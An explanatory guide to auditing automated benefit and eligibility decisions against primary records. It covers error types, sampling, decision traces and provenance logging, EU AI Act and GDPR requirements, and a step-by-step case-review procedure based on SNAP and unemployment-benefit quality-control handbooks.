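# Auditing automated decisions about individuals against source evidence

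## What it means to check a decision against its evidence

Governments and companies use automated systems to make decisions about individuals, such as whom to pay, whom to investigate for fraud, whose application to refuse and whose name to remove from a register. Some systems apply fixed rules to data, and others use statistical models. Auditing one of these decisions against source evidence means comparing it with the original records, such as payslips, birth certificates or court orders, to establish whether it was right. Auditors did this with paper files long before automation. The difficulty now is scale, since one system can make millions of decisions a year and even a very low error rate affects thousands of people.

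The data behind a decision can look sound but be wrong. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended child benefit for families who appeared from airline data to have moved abroad, and later cleared 59 percent of the cases it investigated, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). One family had booked a trip to Portugal but never taken it, as the Northern Irish news site The Detail reported in *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

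### The stages of a decision

Suppose an agency pays a housing benefit to people who earn less than £1,500 a month. Ana, a claimant, earned £1,240 in March, and her employer issued a payslip for that amount. The payslip is the primary record, meaning the original document or first-hand entry that shows a fact about a person. Even a primary record can be wrong, because the employer may have entered a colleague's hours or issued a correction that never reached the agency.

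Software reads a scan of the payslip and stores the amount in a database. The database entry is a derived record, meaning data that people or software have copied, extracted, matched or summarised from primary records. If the software reads the 1 as a 7, the agency's record will show March earnings of £7,240. The British standard on audit evidence, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), treats original documents as more reliable than photocopies or digitised versions, whose reliability may depend on the controls over the conversion.

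The system must then link the earnings to the right person, usually by comparing names, dates of birth and identity numbers across two datasets. This step, called data matching, can join Ana's claim to the payslip of another woman with the same name, or fail to find her payslip. *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) describes how England's Department for Education used payroll data to check whether more than 250,000 new apprentices really had jobs. The match could not confirm a job for 7 percent of them, and at the time of the report the department still had to find out whether this was due to mismatched data or to fraud and error.

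Next, a rule or a model turns the matched data into a result. The rule in Ana's case compares her monthly earnings with £1,500. A programmer may have left last year's limit in the code, or counted refunded travel expenses as pay when the law excludes them. A model typically computes a risk score from many features of a case, and staff investigate the cases with high scores. The score is based on what happened with other people who had similar features, so it can be high for someone who has done nothing wrong, even when all the data about her is correct.

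The decision is the action the agency takes based on the result, in this case stopping Ana's benefit from 1 April. Errors at this stage include stopping the wrong account, or acting on a risk score that its designers meant only as a reason to look further. The last stage is the notice, the letter that tells Ana what the agency decided, why, and how she can appeal. The letter may give the wrong reason, arrive after the money has stopped, or never be sent.

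The decision trace is the stored chain from the decision back through the rule or model and the input data to the primary records. An error early in the process carries through every later step. If the database wrongly holds £7,240, the matching, the rule and the letter can all work as designed, and Ana still loses her benefit. A reviewer who reruns the software on the stored data will get the same wrong answer. In a case check, the reviewer therefore goes back to the primary records and decides the person's case afresh.

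Some faults begin earlier than any one person's file. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises a framework by the legal and computing researchers Cobbe, Lee and Singh. The framework divides automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and sets out which records each stage requires. A contract that set no accuracy standard for the scanning software, for example, might have caused Ana's loss.

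### Kinds of error

The most obvious kind of error is a wrong outcome, such as the agency stopping Ana's benefit when she qualified for it, or continuing to pay someone who did not qualify.

An outcome can be right even when the file lacks the evidence or reasons that the law requires. An agency might stop a man's benefit without ever obtaining his payslip, and he might in fact have earned £1,900. Under American federal guidance from the White House budget office, OMB (2021), a payment is "technically improper" if the right person received the right amount but the agency broke a statute or regulation, for instance by paying before it had all the evidence that a regulation demanded. In some of these cases, the guidance directs agencies to review whether the requirement was necessary at all, since the payment was correct without it. But a single correct payment is weak evidence that the requirement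 was unnecessary, because an agency that skips the evidence will still be right about everyone who happens to qualify, and the missing document matters only for people who do not.

OMB also has a category of "unknown" payments, which an agency cannot classify as correct or incorrect. Agencies report these separately from improper payments, then add the two to decide whether a programme exceeds the legal threshold for closer control. In its guidance, OMB assumes that every unknown payment will eventually turn out to be proper or improper. But if the primary record no longer exists, the payment may stay an unresolved case, in which the available records show neither that the decision was right nor that it was wrong.

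A faulty notice is itself an error, because a person who cannot tell why she lost a benefit cannot easily contest the loss. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Florida's letters ending people's Medicaid coverage, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, violated the constitutional right to due process. The judge ordered the state to include more specific information in the letters about income calculations and eligibility standards (*Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a page by the National Health Law Program, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs.

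The number of errors an audit reports depends heavily on which kinds it counts. Reviewers of SNAP, the American food assistance programme, examine cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. In fiscal year 2023 they found at least one error in 44.5 percent of these cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 percent. The notice was inaccurate in 18 percent and unclear or unspecific in 15 percent, and many cases had errors of timing or procedure. So in more than half of the cases with errors, the state had reached the correct decision. The share of cases with at least one error was 43.81 percent a year later, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

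### Backward and forward checks

An auditor can check backward, starting from a decision and looking for the evidence behind it, or forward, starting from the evidence and looking for the decision it should have produced. Accountants call backward checking vouching and forward checking tracing.

Suppose a pension agency stops payments when a pensioner dies. Auditors who check backward draw 200 stopped pensions and look for a death certificate behind each. One belongs to Maria, who is alive and has no death certificate; her pension was stopped because a clerk typed the wrong pension number. She is a false flag, a person whom the system wrongly marks as ineligible, fraudulent or otherwise in breach. A backward check cannot find Josef, who died in May but whose pension is still paid every month, because it only covers stopped pensions. To find him, the auditors must check forward, drawing 200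 death certificates and looking for the stopped pension that should follow from each. This check would miss Maria because she has no death certificate.

The same logic applies to financial audits. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can test the debts recorded in its books. The Financial Reporting Council notes that this test is not relevant if the auditor suspects that the company has left debts out, and that the auditor should instead examine evidence such as unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

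Forward checks tend to be harder to arrange. The agency has a complete list of its own decisions, but the evidence about people it overlooked may be held by hospitals, employers, other departments, or people who never applied. An audit that samples only decisions will therefore find people the agency wrongly refused but miss those who should have received something and never entered the system.

### How a case check differs from other tests

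Developers usually measure a system's average accuracy by running it on past cases with known answers and counting the matches. This measurement is reliable only if the answers are correct. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, measured a system against clinicians' past decisions and cautions that those decisions are not ground truth, since a system can score well by repeating old mistakes. The answers in test sets built from written rules can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) compared the official answers in several such sets with the underlying policies and case details. For one set of 300 tax cases, rescoring three models against corrected answers changed 62 judgments. The comparisons relied on AI models, without separate adjudication by human experts, so the individual corrections need some caution. Even if every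 answer is correct, an average accuracy of 99.9 percent does not show which people received the wrong decisions.

Testing for bias means comparing error rates or outcomes between groups, such as men and women. A system that wrongs one person in a thousand in every group will pass. But the comparison can reveal patterns that checks of individual cases may miss, such as discretionary refusals that look defensible in each file but fall far more often on one group than on another in similar circumstances.

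Explaining a model's output means showing which inputs produced it. In Ana's case, a perfectly faithful explanation would be that her March earnings exceeded the limit. That explanation would not show that the earnings figure was a misreading, so someone has to check it against the payslip.

### How often, and which people

The calculations that follow use an invented agency to show how much labour it takes to check primary records.

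| Feature of the invented agency | Figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions a year, one per person | 10 million |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 0.1 percent |
| People wronged a year | 10,000 |
| Time for one case check | half an hour |
| Working time per reviewer | 1,600 hours a year |
| Labour needed to check every decision | 5 million hours, or about 3,125 reviewer-years |

A hundred reviewers could check 320,000 decisions a year. If they picked files at random and made no mistakes, they would find about 320 of the 10,000 people.

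The 0.1 percent is the base rate of errors, meaning the share of all decisions that are wrong. Real programmes can have much higher error rates. USDA, the American agriculture department, put SNAP's payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent, though that is a share of benefit money, not of decisions. A low base rate is good for the public, but it makes errors slower to find. At one error in a thousand decisions, a reviewer reads files for about 500 hours to find each one.

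Base rates are easy to confuse with rates among cases an agency has already singled out. Before its 2025 suspensions, HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 child benefit claimants. The National Audit Office reports that matching and preliminary checks left 3,656 for investigation, and that HMRC judged 61 percent of those ineligible. That is roughly 2,230 people, or 1.1 percent of the sample. Even the 1.1 percent is a rough estimate of the share who had left the country, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and the pilot used no data on rail or ferry journeys.

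An auditor who checks only a sample also needs to know how far the result could be from the true error rate. Suppose auditors draw 3,000 of the invented agency's decisions at random and find three wrong. The observed rate is 0.1 percent, but another draw could easily have contained one error, or six. A confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. Here the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 percent, which for 10 million decisions means between about 2,000 and 29,000 people. The "95 percent" means that if auditors repeated the exercise many times, at least 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate.

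Those 3,000 checks take 1,500 hours, less than one reviewer-year. They give a usable but imprecise estimate of how often the system is wrong, and they identify only three of the people it wronged. SNAP's quality control has the same limit at a larger scale. States together review about 50,000 household files a year, according to FOX 4's *USDA*, a news report on the payment error rates, and must act on the errors they find. A household outside the sample gains nothing directly, even if its benefit is wrong for the same reason as a sampled household's.

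The cause of the errors determines whether three names can lead to more. A systematic error comes from a defect in a rule, data feed or model and recurs in every case with the same features. For example, HMRC's travel data wrongly marked people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border. Once an auditor understands one such case, searching for the same route can find others. An isolated error, such as the misread digit on Ana's payslip, affects one case and doesn't lead directly to others. Closer inspection may show that an error that seemed isolated is systematic, as Ana's would be if the scanner misread every payslip from her employer's printer.

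When errors are systematic, auditors can also review the rules instead of each person's case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* proposes that clinicians review the 113 rules behind the kidney system's decisions instead of 21,574 individual organs. The study tested this only as a proof of concept, using a language model instead of clinicians. Reviewing a rule can reveal an outdated medical criterion, but it cannot reveal a mistyped test result for one kidney, because the rule that used the result was sound.

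## Records a system must keep so that its decisions can be checked

To find a mistyped figure, a reviewer needs the figure that the system used and the document it came from. A system that stores only outcomes and current data may have neither. For example, an agency might stop Ana's benefit because someone mistyped her March earnings of £1,240 as £7,240. If a clerk corrects the error in May, the new figure may overwrite the old one. An auditor who opens her file in September would then see that the agency stopped her benefit even though she earned well under the limit, but would not be able to see why.

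Missing records matter most when errors are rare. Suppose the auditors who found three errors in 3,000 of the invented agency's decisions could not judge 30 of those decisions because documents were missing. The sample's error rate could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if all 30 were right, to 1.1 percent, if all 30 were wrong. To measure an error rate of one in a thousand, the agency needs complete records for well over 99 percent of its decisions.

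### What to store at the moment of decision

The system should save its inputs as they stood when it made the decision, including any mistakes. For each input, it should record the date the fact relates to and the date the agency received it. If Ana's employer sends the agency a revised figure for her March pay in May, the first date is in March and the second is in May. An auditor can then tell whether a decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time or was shown to be wrong only by later evidence.

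Each input also needs a link to its primary record. For a document the agency holds, the link can be a file number and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A link to a record in an employer's payroll system works only as long as the employer keeps the record, so saving a copy is safer.

The matching result should show which fields the software compared, which of them agreed and which other people it considered. England's Department for Education would need this detail to separate misspelt names from missing employers among its unconfirmed apprentices. The system should also log incoming records that matched nobody. Josef, for example, was a pensioner whose payments continued after he died. If his death certificate arrived but failed to match, the log entry may be the agency's only trace of his death, because it never made a decision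 to stop his pension.

For a fixed rule, the version record covers the program code and the limits loaded into it. For a statistical model, it covers the trained parameters, the list of input features and the score above which the agency acts. Intermediate values, such as total income after deductions, let a reviewer see where a calculation went wrong without rerunning software that the agency may have replaced.

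If an official took part, the log should record who acted, when, what the screen showed and whether the official changed the result. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to detect benefits fraud. Caseworkers do not see its risk scores, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove. They receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. A log of what each screen showed would let an auditor check, case by case, that the scores were hidden.

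Finally, the agency should keep the notice exactly as sent, with the address and date. Keeping only the template is not enough, because software fills in the reasons separately for each person. The notice cannot replace the rest of the trace, because it may describe the evidence only vaguely, as some notices sent to the survivors of American veterans have done.

For Ana's claim, the decision trace might look like this:

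| Item | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Primary record | Payslip for March, issued by her employer on 27 March |
| Copy received | Scan 88213, received 30 March at 09:14, with its hash |
| Extracted input | Gross pay £7,240; extraction software version 4.2; confidence 71 percent |
| Matching result | Name, date of birth and identity number all agree; no other candidates |
| Rule version | Earnings rule 12; monthly limit £1,500 |
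| Intermediate values | Other income £0; total £7,240; limit exceeded by £5,740 |
| Human action | Official 307 approved a batch of 400 claims, 31 March, 16:02 to 16:08; screen showed totals only |
| Decision | Stop benefit from 1 April |
| Notice | Full text of letter, posted 31 March to the address on file |

A reviewer who follows this trace back to the scan reads £1,240 and can tell that the extraction software made the error. The software had reported low confidence in its reading, but nobody acted on that. The official approved 400 claims in six minutes, less than a second each, so could not have compared them with payslips.

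### Data lineage and the PROV model

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. Organisations often keep it only for whole tables, for instance in a diagram showing that the earnings column in a benefits database comes from the scanning software. To check one person's decision, a reviewer needs the lineage of the individual value, such as the £7,240 entered as that person's earnings.

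*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a web standard adopted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out a common vocabulary for such records. The vocabulary has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the payslip, the scan, the extracted amount or the letter. An activity, such as scanning or extraction, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

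Named relations connect the three types. Each row of this table reads from left to right as one statement about Ana's claim:

| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip | WasAttributedTo | Employer |
| Scan | WasDerivedFrom | Payslip |
| Extraction | Used | Scan |
| Amount of £7,240 | WasGeneratedBy | Extraction |
| Approval of the batch | WasAssociatedWith | Official 307 |
| Official 307 | ActedOnBehalfOf | Agency |

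An entity has fixed aspects, so a thing that changes can become a new entity. In one of the standard's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge are two entities. The £7,240 figure and the clerk's correction in May are likewise separate entities linked by a relation, so an agency that follows the model keeps both. The earnings rule is what the standard calls a plan, a set of steps that an agent intends to follow. A plan is itself an entity, so the trace can also record who changed the earnings limit and when.

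The model has two limits that matter for audits. First, a record that an activity used something does not show that it affected the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. If the agency's software loaded both Ana's payslip and her tenancy agreement, the trace would list both, though only the payslip figure led to the refusal. Second, PROV holds someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid, according to the documentation of prov, a software library for the model. If a technician upgraded the extraction software but left the old version number in a settings file, every trace since then lists the wrong version. Hashes and write-once storage would show whether anyone altered the entry later, but not that it was false from the start.

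### Systems built on language models

If the agency has a language model read each file and draft the decision, the model's instructions serve as part of the decision rule. The trace therefore has to include the full prompt, with any standing instructions that the agency adds to every case. It also has to include the text of the documents that the search software retrieved and passed to the model. Recording only the search terms is not enough, because the same search may return different documents after the agency updates its files.

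The trace needs the exact model version and settings, because a supplier may change the model behind a name or withdraw it, so the name alone is often not enough. It also needs the output itself, because many systems choose words partly at random and rerunning the same prompt may produce a different decision.

Each factual statement in the draft should point to the exact passage it is based on. If the model writes that Ana earned £7,240 in March, the pointer should lead to the gross pay line on page 1 of scan 88213, where a reviewer can see the mistake in seconds. A pointer to "the claimant's file" would make the reviewer search all of it.

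A model's explanation of its decision is also generated output, and nothing in how the model generates it ensures that it describes the computation behind the decision. The model may give a reason that would justify the result instead of the one that caused it. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to have influenced the answer, but it can still omit the deciding factor.

A cited passage can likewise support the model's statement without having influenced its decision. A reviewer, or an AI tool that verifies citations, can check the support by reading the passage, but the agency has to experiment to find out whether the passage had any influence. It could run the stored prompt many times with Ana's pay at £1,240 and many times with it at £1,900. If the model refuses her equally often in both sets, her pay did not determine the refusal, whatever the model cited. This matters less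 for checking Ana's case, since her entitlement depends on her payslip and the law. It matters more when the agency tries to repair the system, because staff who trust a false explanation will fix the wrong part.

Explanations from older scoring systems can mislead too. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer, CK, whom a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal. CK could not have found the reason for her refusal by studying the explanation more closely.

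### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its logging rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for benefits systems, so a supplier might log start times and fault messages, leave out the payslip and rule version used for a decision, and argue that it had complied.

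Some automated decisions fall outside the Act. The Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed rule that compares earnings with £1,500 probably does not meet that definition, but software that reads the payslip might.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already in use when the duties start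 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that introduces a system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore have almost four years before the Act requires it to log anything.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not cover Article 86, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The European consumer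 organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to the underlying documents.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and in CK's case the EU's Court of Justice defined the explanation that people can demand under it. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

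An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used that list to test whether the company's account was true. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal as the standard, but it ruled that a company cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

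The ruling still gives organisations a reason to keep traces, since a company that has discarded them cannot reliably explain the procedure it actually applied. An agency might also argue that its decision was not solely automated because an official approved it, and a judge could compare that claim with a log showing 400 approvals in six minutes.

The same GDPR article also entitles people to a copy of their personal data so that they can check it. The copy would be more useful to Ana than the explanation, because it would show her the £7,240.

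### How long to keep the records

Storage costs are a small obstacle. A 200-kilobyte scan for each of the invented agency's 10 million decisions comes to 2 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard disk. Privacy is the harder problem, because a payslip may reveal a pension contribution, a trade union subscription or a court-ordered deduction. An archive of millions of payslips would attract thieves and tempt officials to use it for other purposes. The GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it.

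The AI Act leaves much of this conflict to other laws. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Suppliers have a similar duty under Article 19. The Future of Life Institute reproduces both articles.

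Keeping logs for only six months is too short for many audits. If the invented agency deletes its logs after six months and auditors arrive on 1 January to examine the previous calendar year, the logs for all decisions made before July, about 5 million, will be gone. A sensible minimum would be to keep each log until the appeal period has ended and the next audit is complete, and longer if the person's case is still in dispute.

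Agencies can reduce the intrusion in other ways, but each has a drawback. They can crop the scan to the gross pay line, but a reviewer then cannot see whether the payslip belonged to another woman with Ana's name. They can delete the scan and keep its hash, which can confirm that a payslip Ana produces later is the same file but cannot recreate a lost one. They can also keep full traces in a separate archive with few authorised readers and a log of every access, which preserves more evidence but means they still hold the sensitive data.

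### What outsiders can obtain

Journalists, researchers and campaigners in the UK rely largely on the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Public bodies should answer requests under the Act within 20 working days, but they can withhold information under a range of exemptions. The requester can then ask for an internal review and, if that fails, complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

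Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's automated detection of fraud and error, all made since 2018 through the public website WhatDoTheyKnow. DWP answered seven without citing an exemption and 24 in part. It refused 16 and replied to the other four that it did not hold the information. The sample leaves out requests made by other routes, so the proportions may not hold for all requests to the department.

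Even the seven successes revealed little about accuracy. One showed only that a data-matching service was not part of a separate national anti-fraud programme, and others produced general guidance documents. DWP withheld its tools' error rates, mostly citing an exemption for information that could harm law enforcement and arguing that fraudsters might use it to evade detection. That argument is plausible for a model's features and thresholds but much weaker for an overall error rate, since knowing how often a system wrongly flags honest claimants would not help a fraudster avoid detection.

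Persistence made a large difference. In four cases DWP released documents only after the requester had complained to the ICO. The department also refused two requests for its fairness analysis of a model that scores applications for benefit advances, then gave the February 2024 analysis to a third requester that August. The analysis showed bias related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. Currie and Spring also found that, in the early years, requests for a named document were more successful than general questions.

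The ICO has since rejected one of DWP's grounds for refusal, ruling in its *Decision notice* (2025) that the department could not withhold information about its AI tools under the exemption for material intended for future publication. A requester who loses at the ICO can go to a tribunal, as Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch did over DWP's data protection assessments (Local Government Lawyer, *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*).

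Freedom of information requests of this kind yield documents about systems but are of little use for checking individual decisions, because other people's case files are personal data and generally exempt. Claimants can request their own files under the UK GDPR. Under the EU's amended rules, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation kept under the AI Act by applying to the authority that supervises the system. A campaign group without such powers could ask volunteers to request their own files and pool them. The group could use these files to show that a fault exists and how it arises, but not to estimate how common errors are, because people who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer.

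## Checking one decision, step by step

The procedure below borrows from two American handbooks for checking decisions one at a time. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control Review Handbook* (2024) covers SNAP, the food assistance programme, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009) covers unemployment benefit. In the procedure below, however, the reviewer sees the system's answer later than in a SNAP review.

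| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question, the rule and the date | Which fact matters, under which version of the law, on which day | The question already contains the agency's figure |
| 2. Freeze the file | Who may know that the case is under review | Someone changed a document after the case was selected |
| 3. Confirm that every record belongs to this person | How many identifying details must agree | The records put the person in two places at once |
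| 4. Fetch the primary records independently | Whom to ask, and by what route | All the evidence came out of the system under review |
| 5. Compare each extracted value | How large a difference matters | The reviewer read the stored value before the document |
| 6. Decide the case afresh | How much of the file to hide from the reviewer | The reviewer's reasons repeat the wording of the notice |
| 7. Compare the two decisions | Whether to compare reasons as well as outcomes | Only disagreements get a second look |
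| 8. Search for evidence the system never saw | Where to stop looking | The search covers only facts that would count against the person |
| 9. Ask the person where records run out | What to ask, and how long to wait | The reviewer treats silence as an admission |
| 10. Classify the result and name the stage that failed | How much proof to require | Cases that nobody could verify count as right |

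### Setting up the check

Ana lost her housing benefit when software misread her March pay of £1,240 as £7,240. Her reviewer needs to check whether she earned less than £1,500 in March, the limit under the law in force when the agency decided. A reviewer who checks only whether the system applied the limit correctly to £7,240 will find that it did and miss the error. The reviewer should take the limit from the law rather than from the agency's code.

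The date matters because people's circumstances and files change. SNAP reviewers judge a household's benefit for one sample month, as of the first day of that month or the day staff authorised the benefit, whichever is later, regardless of when they do the review. In one example from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, a household reports in March that a member has left, and the state does nothing. Reviewers select the case on 3 August, and two days later the state cuts the August benefit from $470 to $414. The reviewer must still examine the original $470 benefit. Otherwise a state could lower its error rate by correcting sampled cases before reviewers examined them.

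Freezing the file serves the same purpose. SNAP's rules forbid state and local offices from adding, removing or altering documents in a sampled case, except for papers that record efforts to gain the household's cooperation. They also treat a local office's advance knowledge of the sample as a source of bias. Ordinary work on the case continues, so the reviewer needs a copy made on the day of selection, with a hash to reveal any later change. Anything that arrives later goes into a separate folder with its date.

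The reviewer then checks whether the records are Ana's. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Investigative Guide* has investigators compare the Social Security number in agency and employer records with the claimant's own card, if possible. One matching detail is seldom enough, because many people share a name and clerks mistype numbers. Ideally, the reviewer settles this before contacting anyone, because a letter to the wrong employer would tell strangers about Ana's claim.

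### Going back to the primary records

Ana's reviewer asks her employer's payroll office for the March figure, and takes the office's address from a public register in case the file names the wrong company. The scan in the agency's archive would expose the misread digit, but not whether the uploaded payslip had been altered.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service lets reviewers reuse a document from the file if it is accurate, covers the right period, cannot go out of date and raises no doubts. A birth certificate usually meets these conditions. A one-year lease that ended on 6 December does not prove the rent for a benefit renewed on 27 December, even if the tenant says the rent is unchanged.

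Results from data matching need more care. The income database that SNAP reviewers must consult can lag by up to two quarters, so finding no wages there does not show that a person had none. If a database is unreliable and not the primary source, the reviewer has to verify its information by other means.

The U.S. Department of Labor puts this work at 10.2 hours per investigation. The half hour allowed for the invented agency is realistic only if a single fact is in dispute and the primary record is already at hand. At 10.2 hours per case, the agency's hundred reviewers could check about 15,700 decisions a year instead of 320,000, and would find about 16 of the 10,000 people the agency had wronged.

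When comparing values, the reviewer should write down the figure from the document before looking at the stored one, because someone who has just read a stored figure of £7,240 may misread a faint 1 in the document as a 7. The reviewer should also check what the figure means, such as whether it is pay before or after tax, and whether it covers a calendar month or four weeks.

A reviewer who sees a stored value of £7,240 can tell what the system decided. One way to prevent this is to have the reviewer type the values from the documents into a form. Software then compares them with the stored values but withholds the differences until the reviewer has made a decision.

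### Deciding first, then comparing

The reviewer now applies the law to the figures from the primary records. Ana earned £1,240, which is below the limit, so she qualifies. The reviewer writes down this decision and the reasons for it before opening the agency's decision.

SNAP reviewers begin by recording what the eligibility worker found and use it to plan their investigation, so their review is not blind. Knowing the worker's findings helps them spot gaps, but they may stop looking as soon as the evidence agrees with those findings. An agency could get the benefits of both informed and blind review by having one person plan the inquiries from the full file and another decide the case from only the evidence collected.

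For SNAP, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service bars anyone from reviewing a decision if they took part in it, discussed it with staff who did, or know the household. States may not use the number of errors a reviewer finds, or the state's error rate, in rating the reviewer's performance. For unemployment benefits, the U.S. Department of Labor requires the reviewing unit to be independent of every unit whose work it checks.

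The comparison should cover reasons as well as outcomes, since an agency can reach the right result for a false reason. When it checks amounts of money, it also needs a tolerance for small errors. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) sets this at $58 for SNAP, so errors up to that amount are left out of a state's official error rate. But $58 a month buys a lot of food for a poor household, and reviewers must still report errors within the tolerance to the state so that it can consider correcting them.

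If supervisors recheck cases, they should include some in which the reviewer found no error. SNAP's rules prohibit rechecking only the cases in which the reviewer found an error. That would remove errors the first reviewer reported by mistake without adding the ones the reviewer missed, so the measured error rate could only fall.

### Looking beyond the file

A file can accurately record everything the agency was told but omit something that nobody reported. Investigators reviewing unemployment benefits therefore search a national directory of newly hired workers. The search runs until 30 days after the week under review, and they must wait at least 37 days for the results. If they closed the case earlier, they have to reopen it.

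This search looks for undeclared work, which can only count against the claimant. A fair reviewer also looks for facts that would help, such as a dependent child whom the claimant never mentioned. For Ana, the reviewer could check for a second job and for pension contributions that the law deducts from earnings. The reviewer also needs to know when to stop. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service tells reviewers to follow every lead, even after meeting its minimum requirements. A programme with less time could set a list of sources in advance and use it for every case.

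Only the person can supply some facts that appear in no record, and they can also explain conflicts between sources. If a tenant reports rent of $400 and the landlord says $600, the SNAP reviewer must ask the tenant about the difference. Both may be telling the truth, for instance if a flatmate pays the other $200. The interview method can also affect the answers. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that tests found a significant loss in quality when investigators interviewed claimants without meeting them in person.

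People may fail to answer because they have moved, are ill or never received the letter. Under SNAP's rules, a household can lose its benefit only if the reviewer can show that it refused to cooperate. The reviewer must still try to complete the case from other evidence, whether or not they can show a refusal.

### Classifying the result

The reviewer classifies the decision as right, wrong or unresolved. The more proof the reviewer requires, the more decisions will be unresolved. When the usual proof can't be obtained, SNAP allows a "likely conclusion", which is a reasoned judgement from other evidence. In one example, a tenant confirms that her rent is still $700 and then stops responding, and her landlord never replies. Her expired lease provided for the tenancy to continue month by month, and the post office confirms that she receives mail at the address. The reviewer may accept the $700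 figure on this evidence.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service does not allow reviewers to use likely conclusions for fluctuating income or to settle contradictions. When the household cannot clear up a contradiction, it tells reviewers to use the most reliable data available and explain their choice. If neither side of the evidence is clearly more reliable, it is more honest to record the result as "unresolved".

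When a decision is wrong, the reviewer names the earliest stage that failed and any later check that should have caught the error. In Ana's case, the earliest failure was the extraction software's misreading, and the official's batch approval should have caught it. Unemployment benefit investigators must also write a summary of each case that explains how they resolved conflicting statements and why they found one party more credible. The file must support everything in the summary. Another reviewer can then retrace the investigator's reasoning.

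### Which records should outweigh which

When records disagree, the reviewer needs grounds for preferring one. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has reviewers consider how old a piece of evidence is, why someone prepared it, who supplied the information, whether it is official, who has had custody of it and how clearly it records the fact. Applied to Ana's March earnings, these tests give roughly this order:

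| Record | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll entry that the employer sends to the reviewer | Highest | Dates from the time, covers March, and never passed through Ana's hands |
| Payslip that Ana supplies | High | Comes from the same source, but Ana has had custody of it |
| Bank statement showing her wages | Moderate | Comes from a third party, but shows pay after tax |
| Ana's own recollection | Low | Depends on memory, and she has an interest in the result |
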